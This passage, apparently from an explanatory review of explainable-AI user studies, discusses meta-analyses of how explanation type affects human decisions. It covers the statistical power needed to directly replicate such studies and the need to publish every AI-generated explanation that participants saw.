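The type of explanation made no significant difference (p = 0.49), but the interval for counterfactuals is wide enough to include a modest benefit or a modest harm, so the result does not show that all types work equally well. Haag suggests that the effect depends on how well an explanation fits the task, which would explain why the type alone predicts so little.

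The analysis covers only right-or-wrong decisions that people made while they could see the explanation. Haag excluded studies in which participants predicted the model's output or saw explanations only after finishing a task. The results therefore do not contradict the finding that contrastive explanations helped people learn about exercise.

### Repeating a user study

An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, covering nine articles, also found a small, non-significant benefit over AI alone. The average result has therefore recurred, although the two analyses share some studies. But an average over many tasks cannot show whether any particular finding would recur. Testing that requires a direct replication, which repeats a study with the same materials and procedure but new participants. Published direct replications of user studies on explanations are hard to find.

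Such replications need many participants because the average effect is small. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09, a study with two groups would need about 1,900 people in each. With 100 in each, it would find a significant difference only about 10% of the time. Two studies of the same true effect could easily get different results by chance, and a small replication that found no significant difference would be only weak evidence against the original.

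Larger effects take fewer participants to replicate. In the exercise experiment, contrastive explanations with a predicted foil beat one-sided ones by about 0.35 of a standard deviation. A replication would need about 130 people per group, or more if the original result overestimated the effect. The finding that time pressure raised overreliance by 18 percentage points is also a good candidate for replication, because only one of the original team's two experiments found a significant increase.

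A replication needs the original cases, the AI's recommendations and the exact explanations. If a language model wrote the explanations, knowing the model's name and the prompt is not enough to recreate them, because the model may produce different text the next time or no longer be available. Researchers can avoid this problem by publishing every explanation that participants saw.
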